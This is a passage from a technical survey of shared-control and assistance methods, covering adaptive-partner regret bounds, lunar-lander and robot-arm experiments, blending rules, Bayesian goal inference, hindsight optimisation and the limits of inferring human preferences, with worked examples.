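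| What the partner may do | Policy regret over T episodes |
|---|---|
| Remember all the agent's past policies | Proportional to T in the worst case |
| Remember little or nothing, but change the rule for responding | Exponentially large in H in the worst case |
| Remember a fixed number of episodes and respond by a fixed rule | Proportional to T in the worst case, until T reaches about A^(HS) |
| The same, and respond consistently | Grows with √T, given a suitable algorithm |

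If the partner doesn't remember the agent's past policies, ignores the current one and never changes, the problem is an ordinary MDP, as in the reduction.

*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) gives a simple example of why a partner's unlimited memory is so damaging. The partner expects the agent to use one of two conventions, but the agent doesn't know which. If the agent follows the right one from the start, it earns 2 per round. If it ever uses the other, the partner switches permanently to a safe action that earns 1. An agent that picks at random earns 1.5 on average, and no strategy can guarantee more against both kinds of partner. A driver who turns off an assistance system after one bad experience and never turns it back on behaves in much the same way as this partner.

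More surprisingly, a learning agent can do badly even when its partner forgives past mistakes. Loftin and Oliehoek consider partners with whom any fixed strategy the agent commits to earns the same long-run average reward, whatever happened before. For every learning algorithm, they construct such a partner with whom the algorithm does worse than the best fixed strategy. This partner takes longer and longer to settle into a response to the agent's strategy, so the agent always stops testing too early.

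Even a sensible partner can take increasingly long to adjust to a change in the agent's behavior. Someone who responds to the agent's most frequent past action, a rule called fictitious play, would need to see a new action more than 1,000 times before responding to it if the agent had already used the old one 1,000 times. In Loftin and Oliehoek's example, the agent would get no reward from testing the new action for 500 rounds, although that action would eventually earn the maximum. Their theorem shows that a guarantee needs some assumption about how long people take to adjust. It doesn't imply that agents fail with such partners in general, since it relies on a partner built to defeat a particular algorithm.

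Liu and colleagues find that limiting the partner's memory to the last few rounds may not be enough, because a player can carry old information forward by encoding it in new actions. They use a stronger condition in which the influence of older events fades exponentially. With a fading factor of one half, if the last nine rounds are held fixed, earlier rounds can change an action's probability by only about 0.1 per cent of its value. Their method for directly minimising their version of policy regret also requires the partner's strategy to change slowly.

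In the third row of Nguyen-Tang and Arora's results, the partner has a fixed response rule and limited memory, but the agent still faces too many possibilities. With two actions, ten states and five steps, there are 2⁵⁰ policies, or about a million billion, and the agent may learn nothing about the partner's response to one policy from its response to another. Consistency removes this problem by requiring the partner's behaviour in a given state and step to depend only on what the agent's policies do there. The agent can then reuse what it learned from one policy when it evaluates another. If the partner remembers several episodes, the agent must also switch policies rarely and keep each one long enough for the partner's response to settle.

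Real drivers probably violate consistency to some extent. A guard that fails once on a motorway may make a driver more careful in town, where the guard behaves as before. Nguyen-Tang and Arora allow approximate consistency, but the error adds a term proportional to T, so the average loss no longer shrinks to zero. Their agent also sees the full state and the partner's actions, and their algorithms search through every possible policy, which would be practical only in tiny problems.

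*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) comes closer to shared control by combining an adaptive partner with a hidden state. The regret again grows with √T, and Arora proves that no algorithm can achieve a better rate, even with a partner who never adapts. The result assumes that the partner's memory is limited or fades quickly, that small changes in the agent's policy cause only small changes in the partner's response, and that a short run of observations reveals differences in how the world works. The proof does not show that human operators meet these conditions.

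Arora's algorithm is optimistic. It considers all the models that fit the data so far, picks the policy with the highest reward under any of them, and keeps using it until the model no longer fits the data or a time limit runs out. This could get an agent out of the lane-change trap, since data collected with the guard on can't rule out that drivers would be careful without it. The algorithm would therefore switch the guard off and observe how drivers behave. It would find the better policy, but only by exposing drivers to the accidents the guard was meant to prevent.

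## Can the agent learn to help without a model of the human?

The guarantees for adaptive partners depend on assumptions about people that a designer can rarely check. Many practical systems avoid such assumptions by treating the operator's input as another sensor reading, alongside speed and position. The agent then learns from reward which actions work well for each input. If the operator has a private goal, the simple reduction to an MDP fails and no theorem guarantees success, so the evidence for this approach is mostly experimental.

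### Learning from acceptance and rejection

Iosti and colleagues studied the case with the least access, where the agent learns only whether the joint system accepted or rejected each action. The aim is to make as few failed moves as possible. The agent is a recurrent neural network, which keeps a list of numbers that it updates at each step, so its output can depend on earlier events.

Avraham and Mirsky, who reuse this learner, describe how it is trained. The network gives every action a probability, and the agent uses these probabilities to choose its next action. Training then adjusts the network to reflect whether the joint system accepted that action. The network contains no estimate of the operator's goal or reward.

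An agent can help more if it remembers past moves. Suppose the operator repeats "left, left, right" forever, and the agent has to match each move without seeing it first. An agent without memory does best by always going left, which succeeds two times in three. But as in the coin example, each success or failure reveals what the operator did, so an agent that remembers the operator's last two moves can predict the next one every time.

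Iosti and colleagues varied the formula for scoring the network's errors, the balance between trying new actions and repeating good ones, and how far ahead the training looks. Such a learner can still fail badly, as this one did on Avraham and Mirsky's combination lock.

### When reward teaches a network the hidden state

A recurrent network has the capacity to store the operator's hidden state, but it may not learn to do so from reward. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) tested this with hidden automata, simple machines that move from state to state as symbols arrive. No human took part. The agent chose about half of the symbols, and the rest were random. It saw every symbol but never the machine's state, and it received a reward of 1 only if the machine ended in an accepting state.

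In the "parity" task, the symbols are 0s and 1s, and the agent wins if the number of 1s at the end is even. A perfect agent wins 75 per cent of the time, because it can make the count even whenever it chooses the last symbol and wins half the time otherwise. Random play wins 50 per cent of the time, which is 67 per cent of the best possible score.

Allchin also trained a simple classifier (a probe) to read the true state from the network's internal activity. With a basic training method, A2C, the agent reached 66 per cent of the best score on parity, no better than random play, and the probe did about one percentage point better than always guessing the most common state. With proximal policy optimization (PPO), a stronger and widely used method, the agent reached about 80 per cent, and the probe beat that baseline by 13 to 20 points. The same type of network tracked the state perfectly when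 the training data included the right answers, so it had enough capacity.

More training helped on only some tasks. With five times as much A2C training, the score rose from 51 to 95 per cent of the best score on a task that requires counting in threes, but stayed at 67 per cent on parity.

Allchin's tentative explanation is that the reward carries almost no information about early actions. After a single random symbol, an even and an odd count are equally likely, whatever the agent did before. An earlier action can affect the result only if the agent controls all the later steps or its later actions respond to the count. If its actions don't respond to the count and it controls half the steps, the upper limit on the learning signal for the earlier action halves with each later step, falling to about a thousandth of its original size after ten. The agent therefore has to keep count before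 it can learn from the reward that counting helps.

Parity is a permutation automaton, meaning that no symbol takes two different states to the same next state, so no symbol can erase the effect of earlier ones. Allchin randomly generated 153 new automata and trained agents on each with PPO. The agents failed to learn the state adequately in 86 of the 103 permutation automata and in 20 of the 50 others. By analogy, an operator who restarts a routine after every warning beep should be easier to learn than one who keeps a running count. This is a guess about people based on small artificial automata, most with fewer than a dozen states.

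The agents rarely scored well without learning the automaton's state. They failed to learn the state of 106 automata, and reached at least 85 per cent of the best score on only two of those.

Better observations made a large difference. In a five-state counting task, Allchin added a symbol that identified the current state one time in ten and was otherwise noise. The probe's advantage over guessing rose from 14 to 38 points, and the agent reached 90 per cent of the best score. An operator's input can provide similar clues. When someone steers towards a landing site, each key press reveals a little about where the site is, even if some presses are mistakes.

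### Reddy and colleagues' method, step by step

Reddy and colleagues brought deep learning to this problem in 2018, using the lunar lander with the hidden landing site. Their agent earns the two-part reward described earlier, which includes the person's verdict on the flight. Each flight then goes as follows:

1. The program attaches the operator's current input to the eight numbers that describe the craft.
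2. A neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units estimates the value Q of each of the six actions.
3. The agent discards actions with low values and executes whichever of the rest is closest to the operator's input.
4. The program stores the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation.
5. When the flight ends, the network trains on random samples of the stored steps.

Training starts only after the flight ends because updating the network after every step can make the game lag, which disturbs the person's control.

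The agent learns to act on information about the landing site, although its network never represents the site. Suppose the craft is hovering in the middle of the screen. When the operator presses "left", flights in which the craft then moves left tend to succeed more often than flights in which it moves right. The network therefore learns to assign a higher value to moving left when the input is "left", and the opposite happens for "right".

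Q-learning suits this arrangement because it is off-policy, meaning it can learn the value of the best actions while the agent takes different ones. So the agent can defer to the operator during training and still learn what it should have done.

Step 3 depends on a tolerance α between 0 and 1. A higher α gives the human more control, the opposite of its effect in weighted blends. The agent first subtracts the worst action's value from all six values, then keeps every action whose adjusted value is at least (1 − α) times the best adjusted value. It measures closeness by counting matches in steering and engine setting.

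Suppose the craft is falling fast and the operator steers left with the main engine off. The values below are made up for illustration.

| Action | Value Q | Adjusted value | Matches with the operator's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, engine on | −2 | 8 | 1 |
| Left, engine off | −8 | 2 | 2 |
| No steering, engine on | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| No steering, engine off | −7 | 3 | 1 |
| Right, engine on | −5 | 5 | 0 |
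| Right, engine off | −10 | 0 | 1 |

With α = 0.6, an action must have an adjusted value of at least 4, and only the three actions with the engine on qualify. Of these, "left, engine on" is closest to the operator's input, so the agent keeps the operator's steering and turns on the engine. With α = 0, the agent would take the best action, "no steering, engine on", whatever the operator pressed. With α = 0.9, the threshold falls to 1 and the agent executes the operator's own choice.

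The threshold is relative, so it does not guarantee safety. One disastrous action can make other bad actions pass. If the worst action in the table had a value of −1,000 instead of −10, every other action would pass at α = 0.6, including the operator's original choice.

### Why the agent shouldn't simply take the best action

The agent could always execute the highest-value action and use the operator's input only as information. Reddy and colleagues avoid this because people give worse inputs when an agent keeps overriding them. Normally, a pilot who presses "left" for too long sees the craft drift too far and presses "right". If the agent keeps replacing the command, the pilot no longer sees this effect. They may hold the key down longer, try the other direction or give up, so the agent learns less from their next inputs about where they want to land. It has no other clue to the landing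 site, so its own decisions also get worse.

This argument rests on earlier research on human control, because Reddy and colleagues did not compare people under different tolerances. Their results with simulated pilots do fit the argument. The "sensor" pilot ignores gravity and only fires the side thruster that points towards the site, so its input effectively just indicates the site's direction. It did best with α = 0, when the agent took over completely. The "laggy" and "noisy" pilots, which fly competently apart from one handicap each, did best with α at about 0.5.

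### Results with simulated pilots

At each step, the laggy pilot has an 85 per cent chance of repeating its previous action, so a typical action lasts about seven frames, or 0.13 seconds. The noisy pilot follows a near-optimal policy but picks a random action 30 per cent of the time.

| Pilot | Success alone | Success with the agent | Crashes alone | Crashes with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
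| None (agent alone) | – | 0.026 | – | 0.156 |
| Sensor | 0.000 | 0.060 | 1.000 | 0.650 |
| Laggy | 0.150 | 0.287 | 0.750 | 0.186 |
| Noisy | 0.150 | 0.240 | 0.700 | 0.160 |

The agent alone rarely succeeded because it had no information about where to land. The laggy pilot and the agent did much better together than either did alone, which is good evidence that the agent was using the pilot's input. But most of the improvement was in safety. The laggy pilot's crash rate fell by 56 percentage points, while its success rate rose by only 14. More than half of the assisted flights ended in neither a success nor a crash. A pilot with no handicap succeeded 72 per cent of the time without help.

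The agent needed 236 flights with the laggy pilot and 800 with the sensor pilot. Each flight lasts up to 20 seconds, so the first set would take at most about 80 minutes, which a patient person could manage, and the second at most about four and a half hours.

Reddy and colleagues also tested whether an agent trained with one pilot could help another. Each success rate below comes from 100 flights.

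| Agent trained with | Helping the sensor pilot | Helping the laggy pilot | Helping the noisy pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pilot | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Sensor pilot | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Laggy pilot | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Noisy pilot | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

An agent that had never flown with a pilot helped the laggy pilot about as well as one trained with that pilot, 0.29 against 0.31. Reddy and colleagues conclude that an agent could learn the basics alone, so that people would be needed only for fine-tuning. This seems right for the laggy pilot, who mostly needs help keeping the craft stable. It doesn't hold for the noisy pilot, who succeeded in only 4 per cent of flights with the agent trained alone and 21 per cent with an agent trained for the purpose. With no agent, the noisy pilot succeeded in 15 per cent of flights in the earlier test.

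The sensor pilot got above 10 per cent only with an agent that had learned to read its signals. Its 46 per cent here is far higher than the 6 per cent in the first test, possibly because Reddy and colleagues changed the reward to suit this pilot in an experiment in between. With 100 flights per cell, differences of a few points, such as those among the agents helping the laggy pilot, could easily be luck.

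### Results with people

Twelve people then played the game, which Reddy and colleagues made easier by strengthening the craft's legs. Each participant practised for 20 flights and then flew 30 with the agent and 30 without, in an order that varied between participants. The agent had trained alone beforehand and was then fine-tuned on each person's flights. Its tolerance was 0.6 while the person pressed a key and zero otherwise, so releasing the keys handed control to the agent. Participants had an extra key for deliberately doing nothing.

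All 12 participants succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less with the agent than without it. Schaff and Walter report success rates of 30 to 80 per cent with the agent, depending on the person. Participants found the agent especially useful for avoiding crashes but somewhat inconsistent, and felt it slowed the descent too much.

The human team also crashed significantly more often than the agent alone. This counts against the team less than it seems to, because in the simulations the agent alone neither succeeded nor crashed in about four flights in five, and a craft that never tries to land at a particular place can avoid a good deal of danger. The person gave the team a goal, and pursuing it added risk. Still, if avoiding crashes were all that mattered, the agent alone would be the better choice.

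In a second study, four people flew a real quadrotor, seeing only through its camera. They had to land it on a pad within 30 seconds while pointing the camera at one of four objects, such as a red chair. The agent knew where the pad was but not which object the person had to film. Each person made 20 flights with the agent and 20 without. The agent again raised the success rate and lowered the crash rate, but the person and agent together again crashed more often than the agent alone. Because only four people took part, Reddy and colleagues call the evidence mainly anecdotal.

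The quadrotor study shared control differently from the lander study. The tolerance was 1 whenever the person pressed a key and 0 when they did not. A tolerance of 1 lets every action through, so the quadrotor did exactly what the person commanded, and the agent flew only when the person let go. In the terms of Abbink and colleagues, this is closer to traded control than to shared control. Participants used it that way, first turning the camera themselves and then leaving the agent to land.

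### Correcting as little as possible

Choosing the closest acceptable action works with six options but not with continuous thrust, where there are infinitely many. Schaff and Walter (2020) instead used a residual policy, which in robotics is a learned correction that the robot adds to an existing controller's output. Here the person is the existing controller, which gives the additive correction a = h + u from the first section. The agent chooses u after seeing the state and h.

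The method also drops the person's verdict. The agent gets only a general reward for things that matter whatever the goal, such as not crashing, and it solves

minimise E‖u‖ subject to J > d

where E‖u‖ is the average size of the correction, J is the expected discounted general reward, and d is a floor that the designer sets. The agent should interfere as little as it can while keeping the reward above the floor. The person remains responsible for choosing the goal and may even change it in mid-flight.

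During training, a multiplier λ balances keeping corrections small against earning reward. The size of the correction gets a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and the reward a weight of λ/(1 + λ), so at λ = 9 the reward gets 90 per cent of the weight. λ rises when the reward is below the floor, so the agent learns to intervene more, and falls when the reward is above it, so the agent learns to intervene less. Abu-Khalaf and colleagues also discourage large corrections in their linear system, but they penalise the agent's effort with a fixed weight, which the designer has to choose in advance.

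The floor applies to the average, so it doesn't rule out an occasional disaster. If a safe flight scored 100, a crash scored −100 and the floor were just under 80, the agent could crash one flight in ten and still satisfy the constraint.

Training took 100 million steps, or about 23 days of continuous flying at the lander's 50 frames a second, so Schaff and Walter trained the agent with programs that imitated people. They then tested it on 16 people in the lander game, without adjusting it to each person. Each person also flew with a placebo agent that did nothing, and nobody was told which agent was which.

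Participants succeeded in 90 per cent of flights on average with the real agent, and each did significantly better with it than with the placebo. The same agent also helped them fly to a target in mid-air, although it had never trained on this task and had no information about which task they were doing. The 90 per cent is hard to compare with Reddy and colleagues' 30 to 80 per cent, because the two versions of the game differ in the controls and the strength of the craft's legs. Participants rated the real agent as more consistent than the placebo, even though the placebo never did anything. Perhaps they blamed the placebo for the craft's unfamiliar physics.

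The results were weaker in a simulated drone task with another 16 people. Seven of them succeeded significantly more often with the agent, and 11 crashed significantly less. The agent often steadied the drone by overriding their commands, and more flights ran out of time. A general reward always favors some goals at least slightly, and this one encouraged low speed and level flight during training, which hinders someone who needs to tilt the drone and hurry.

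### Blending with large pretrained policies

By 2026, an assisting robot could get most of its skill from a vision-language-action model, a robot policy trained on large collections of robot data that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *SAPS* combines one such model, π0.5, with a person holding a gamepad, without any further training. The program mixes the person's command with the policy's after the policy has chosen its own. Because the policy never receives the person's command as an input, it responds to the person only through what the person has changed in the scene.

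When the person gives no command, the policy has full control. Otherwise, the program uses takeover, an even blend or the variable blend mentioned earlier, in which the policy's share depends on the angle θ between the two commands:

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ))

Under this last rule, the policy's share is 99.8 per cent when the commands point in the same direction, 50 per cent when they are at right angles, and 0.2 per cent when they are opposite. A person can therefore take control by pushing against the robot.

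Fourteen people tried the system in simulation, and 13 of them also used a real robot arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup. They did not know which rule was active.

| Method | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Average of the two | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Share depends on the angle | 75.0% | 67.2% |
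| Person takes over | 65.5% | 77.4% |

People steered for less than half the time under all three rules. Each rule did significantly better than the person alone on the real arm, but only the angle rule did so in simulation. Averaging gave no benefit in simulation, probably because one task required the person to keep moving against the policy, and two opposite commands of equal strength cancel out. Taking over, the simplest rule, had the highest success rate on the real arm, and it is again closer to trading control than to sharing it.

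These tasks suited the comparison because the policy almost always failed on its own. In simulated kitchen tasks, the policy alone already completed 91 per cent of the steps it attempted. The angle rule raised this to 95 per cent, with an expert user steering about 14 per cent of the time.

One man with quadriplegia, who was very experienced with robot arms, also tried the system at home. With assistance, he was 15.5 per cent faster on the real arm and succeeded just as often. He still found direct control less work and ranked it first, a preference that success rates and times would not have shown.

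Other recent systems connect the person and the policy more closely. *FlashBack* takes a method that transforms the operator's action with a generative model and speeds it up enough to run in real time. Assistron, another 2026 system, feeds the person's commands into a pretrained policy as it generates movements, and automatically identifies when the person needs to step in. Sha and colleagues trained their nut-threading residual agent in simulation, with a program in place of the human.

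Pretraining makes the robot much better at manipulating objects, but the person's goal remains hidden from it. *SAPS* does not estimate what the person is trying to do, so it can fail when the policy is confidently wrong. If the robot reaches for the wrong cup, the person has to keep pushing until the camera view changes enough for the policy to pick the right one.

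## Can the agent infer what the human wants?

A robot reaching for the wrong cup could change course much sooner if it estimated which cup the person wanted. In goal inference, the designer lists the possible goals and supplies a model of how people act when pursuing each one. The agent then infers the probable goal from the person's inputs. The estimate depends heavily on the list and the model, and the designer can rarely check either.

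### Two cups and a noisy hand

Suppose there is one cup on the left and one on the right, and the agent starts by giving each a probability of 0.5. The designer assumes that people press the key for the cup they want 80 per cent of the time and the other key 20 per cent of the time. When the person presses "left", Bayes' rule gives

P(left cup | "left") = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80

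A second press of "left" raises this probability to (0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.94, and a press of "right" then lowers it back to 0.80. Only the difference between the number of "left" and "right" presses matters, so 11 presses of "left" and 9 of "right" also give 0.94.

Now suppose this person really presses the correct key only 55 per cent of the time, perhaps because of a tremor.

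| Lead of "left" over "right" | Agent's belief, assuming 80% | Correct belief at 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 press | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 2 presses | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| 5 presses | 0.999 | 0.73 |

An agent that sets off for a cup only once it is more than 90 per cent sure the human wants it will wait until that cup is two presses ahead. If the 80 per cent figure is correct, this takes about three presses on average, and the agent picks the wrong cup 6 per cent of the time. If the true figure is 55 per cent, it takes about four presses, and the agent picks the wrong cup 40 per cent of the time, although it is still 94 per cent sure of its choice.

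People with joysticks don't choose between two keys, so researchers use a more general model of noisy choice, in which the probability of an input u in situation x falls exponentially with its cost for the goal g:

P(u | x, g) ∝ e^(−β × cost(u, x, g))

β sets how reliably the person picks inputs with a low penalty. At β = 0 the person picks inputs at random, and at a very high β they nearly always pick the input with the lowest penalty. If the penalty for the wrong key is one unit higher than for the right key, β = 1.39 reproduces the person who presses the right key 80 per cent of the time, and β = 0.20 reproduces the one who presses it 55 per cent of the time.

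*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) uses a model of this type, maximum entropy inverse optimal control, to help people pick up objects with a robot arm. The cost of an input includes the cost of the remaining path to the object. The system can learn these costs from demonstrations, but the experiment used a simple hand-written cost based on distance.

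In shared control, the robot can mistake its own movements for evidence of what the person wants. Many methods estimate the goal from where the robot's hand started and where it is now, but the robot contributes to that movement too. If it pushes towards the left cup and then counts the movement as evidence, it becomes more confident in its guess without any new input from the person. Javdani and colleagues avoid this by counting only the person's inputs. When the person lets go of the joystick, the arm may keep moving, but the estimated probability of each goal doesn't change.

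### Helping before the goal is clear

The agent also has to decide how to act on its estimate. Dragan and Srinivasa describe a widely used method in *A Policy-Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013). The agent predicts the person's most likely goal, works out how it would reach that goal alone, and blends its action with the person's, usually giving itself a larger share when it is more confident. They show that several older methods are special cases that set the share by different rules. For example, if a robot takes over when its confidence passes a threshold, its share jumps from zero to one.

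The weakness is that the agent often becomes confident late. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017), people used a robot arm to spear one of several bites of food on a plate. A method that waited for a confident prediction took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its threshold, and it assisted for only 31 per cent of the time. The robot could have helped from the start, because every bite required turning the fork and moving it towards the plate.

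Hindsight optimisation gives the robot a way to find such actions. For each goal g, the robot estimates Q_g, the total remaining cost if it takes a certain action now and the goal is g. It then averages over its beliefs b(g) and picks the action with the lowest result:

Q(b, a, u) = Σ_g b(g) Q_g(x, a, u)

Here are some made-up costs for a hand that is still some way from a cup and a canteen:

| Action | Cost if the goal is the cup | Cost if the goal is the canteen | Average at 50/50 | Average at 80/20 for the cup |
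|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Move forward between them | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Head for the cup | 7 | 11 | 9 | 7.8 |
| Head for the canteen | 11 | 7 | 9 | 10.2 |

When the robot has no idea which object the person wants, it moves forward, which helps either way. It heads for the cup once the probability that the person wants the cup exceeds 0.75. An overconfident model still does harm, because it can make the robot commit too early. After one press, a robot that assumes the person's presses are 80 per cent accurate heads for the cup, but if they are only 55 per cent accurate, it should keep moving forward.

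Finding the best action in a POMDP is usually intractable, so the method calculates each cost as if the robot will learn the true goal right after its next action, hence the name "hindsight". The method therefore assigns no value to learning the goal, and the robot won't nudge the joystick to test how the person reacts. Javdani and colleagues consider this an advantage, since people keep providing inputs anyway and would probably dislike being probed. They also add a penalty for departing from the person's command.

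### Faster, but not always preferred

In the 2015 study, ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They picked up each object once with hindsight optimisation and once with a blend based on Dragan and Srinivasa's method. Hindsight optimisation was significantly faster (p = 0.006) and required less joystick input (p = 0.021).

The participants still leaned towards the blend. When asked whether they would like to use each system, they rated the blend 4.9 out of 7 and hindsight optimisation 4.1. On a direct comparison, where 1 meant the blend and 7 meant hindsight optimisation, the average answer was 2.9. Neither result was statistically significant. One participant agreed that hindsight optimisation was faster after some practice but disliked the feeling that the robot had a mind of its own. Some of those who preferred hindsight optimisation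 let the robot do most of the work and only corrected its direction, while those who preferred the blend often pushed against the robot.

The blend in this comparison measured confidence by the distance to the nearest place where the hand could grasp an object, and gave no help beyond a set distance. The other method was therefore faster at least partly because it helped earlier, and a blend with a better measure of confidence might have narrowed the gap.

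In the 2017 experiments, people again finished faster and with less input. They had no significant preference in the simple grasping task, but preferred hindsight optimisation in the feeding task, where they especially liked the early help with turning the fork. People seem more willing to give up some control when doing so spares them tedious work.

### Assistance games

Javdani and colleagues assume that people act as if the robot weren't helping. Assistance games, which Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues introduced in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), drop this assumption. The person and the robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on, and the robot starts with a probability distribution over the possibilities. As Mirsky and colleagues point out, teaching, learning and communication then become part of the decision they face together.

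For example, suppose an operator wants the left of two cups that stand close together. Steering straight at it takes 4 seconds if the robot helps with the right cup. But the early inputs look the same for both cups, so half the time the robot helps with the wrong one, which adds 6 seconds. Steering straight therefore averages 4 + ½ × 6 = 7 seconds. Swinging wide to the left takes 5 seconds and shows the robot which cup the operator wants, so the pair is faster on average if the operator exaggerates.

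A robot that expects exaggeration also interprets ordinary inputs differently. If a third cup stood in the middle, the robot would take a direct path as a sign that the person wanted the middle cup, because it would expect someone who wanted the left one to swing wide. This is efficient when both partners know and follow this convention, but a person who doesn't know it and steers straight for the left cup would get the middle one.

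Assistance games are also hard to solve. Fern and Tadepalli studied a much simpler assistant that only suggests actions for the user to accept or reject. Even for this assistant, according to Javdani and colleagues, choosing the best suggestion is PSPACE-complete. That puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast general method for these. A simple greedy rule still keeps the assistant's losses within a known bound.

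### Does inference beat raw input?

An agent can also skip inference and learn directly from inputs and rewards, as in Reddy and colleagues' lunar lander. They used the laggy simulated pilot to test whether goal inference would improve that agent. One version applied Bayes' rule with a model of how a pilot flies to each landing site and gave the agent the most probable site. Another used a recurrent network to predict the site from past flights, and a third gave the agent only the raw input.

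Both predictions outperformed raw input, and Bayes' rule did best. The size of the improvement over raw input depended on how much the agent deferred to the pilot. Bayes' rule suited this pilot unusually well because the pilot flew almost optimally apart from its slow reactions, so the model of its behaviour was roughly right. Reddy and colleagues recommend Bayesian inference when the designer has a roughly accurate model of the user, and a trained predictor when the goals are known but the user's behaviour isn't.

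They did not run this comparison with people. They also warn that a person's systematic errors can stop standard inference from recovering what that person wants. A model that assumes competent flying would probably make errors with their sensor pilot, which only signals the direction of the site.

### Training the belief and the policy together

Designers of most systems that infer goals fit the human model to data first, then build the assistance around it. In *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026) train the two together in a system called BRACE. One part computes the probability of each goal. The other uses those probabilities and context such as obstacle positions to set γ, the weight in a blend of the person's action and an expert program's action. When a trial goes badly, training adjusts both parts.

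Inference starts with a noisy-choice model fitted to 1,968 cursor movements whose targets were known. The model scores each input by how much its angle and strength differ from the ideal for each target, with β = 10. Under this model, a single input aimed straight at one target makes that target about 39 times as likely as an equally distant one 30 degrees away. Farhadi and colleagues therefore smooth the probabilities over time and recalibrate them. On 194 new movements, a quarter of the way along the path, the most probable target was correct 74.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 91.2 per cent halfway and 98.7 per cent at three quarters.

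Twelve people tested the system by steering a cursor past obstacles with a game controller, making 72 attempts in each condition.

| Condition | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 72.1% | 8.44 s |
| Person sets the assistance level | 86.8% | 4.50 s |
| Reddy and colleagues' method | 89.8% | 5.62 s |
| IDA, which steps in only when the expert's action looks better | 92.5% | 5.07 s |
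| BRACE | 98.3% | 3.30 s |

The average weight on the expert rose from 0.28 at the start of an attempt to 0.74 later. Some of the benefit may have come from the screen, which highlighted the inferred target and showed how much the system was helping, so participants could correct a wrong guess early.

Tests with simulated people gave similar rankings. BRACE put a block in the correct one of three bins 86 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for Reddy and colleagues' method and 68 per cent for IDA. In a simpler reaching task, Farhadi and colleagues report 4.8 goals a minute for BRACE and 3.7 for IDA. They give this advantage as 29.7 per cent in one place, which matches those rates, but as 17.9 per cent in another.

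The evidence for training the two parts together comes from versions with something removed:

| Version | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted belief, then frozen | 81.5% | 4.13 s |
| Trained together from the start | 90.7% | 3.49 s |
| Fitted first, then trained together | up to 94.9% | 3.08 s |

In a separate test, replacing the belief with equal probabilities for all goals raised the average time from 3.12 to 3.96 seconds. That is slightly faster than with the frozen belief, so if the two tests used the same task, a carefully fitted belief helped no more than treating all goals as equally likely. Farhadi and colleagues explain that even a well-calibrated belief can make the controller back off in narrow gaps or help too early. However, joint training shifts probability towards whatever improves control, so the trained probabilities may no longer be accurate estimates of what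 the person wants. A designer should check their accuracy before showing them to the user.

Farhadi and colleagues also prove, under several assumptions, that the best weight on the expert falls as the goal becomes less certain. An expert action aimed at one particular goal is risky when the goal is unclear. Hindsight optimisation can still help a great deal when the goal is unknown, because the robot can make moves that suit all the possible goals, such as moving a fork towards the whole plate.

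Acting on a single best guess of the human's goal can lead to a higher average loss than compromising between the possible goals. Suppose two goals are equally likely, one calls for a weight of 0.2 and the other for 0.8, and the loss is the squared distance from the ideal weight. If the agent guesses one goal and uses its weight, the loss is 0 half the time and 0.6² = 0.36 otherwise, which averages 0.18. With a weight of 0.5, the loss is always 0.3² = 0.09, half as much.

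### Behaviour alone does not fix the goal

All these methods assume something about how people turn goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) that no amount of observed behaviour can replace that assumption. They split a person's policy into a reward, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns any reward into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, and any reward can be paired with some planner to produce exactly that behaviour.

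In the two-cup example, a person who wants the left cup and presses the correct key 80 per cent of the time presses "left" as often as a person who wants the right cup and presses the correct key 20 per cent of the time. If the agent considers these two cases equally likely at the start, it will still give each a probability of 0.5 however many presses it observes.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the observer can't solve this problem by preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program. One short explanation is that the person is perfectly rational and wants to press the keys they press. Another is that the person wants the opposite and fails every time. Both are about as short as a description of the behaviour. A realistic account has to spell out both the person's desires and their biases, so the observer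 has no reason to choose it for its simplicity.

This objection is less damaging than it sounds when an operator is steering a robot arm towards one of three cups. The designer can reasonably assume that the operator isn't trying to avoid the cup they keep steering towards. But that assumption can't come from the operator's inputs, and milder forms of the problem are common. For example, a person might want the right-hand cup but have a weak hand that presses "left" 55 per cent of the time. After 100 presses, "left" leads by ten on average. With that lead, an agent that assumes 80 per cent accuracy puts the odds at 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, in favour of the wrong cup, and more presses tend to make it more confident in that mistake.

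Smaller errors in the human model can also mislead the agent. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) shows that a tiny bias in behaviour, if chosen to do the most damage, can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. It also identifies conditions under which the reward error is at most proportional to the model error. Improving the human model is worth the effort under those conditions, but a designer may find it hard to tell whether they hold for a particular user.

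### Weaker assumptions and richer models

One reply is to assume less. The agent can eventually identify the right cup by going with the majority of key presses, as long as the person presses the correct key more than half the time, independently on each press. This can take many presses. If the person is right 55 per cent of the time, the majority favours the correct cup only about 82 per cent of the time after 100 presses. The majority also doesn't tell the agent how confident to be, which it needs to know when deciding whether to keep moving forward or head for a cup.

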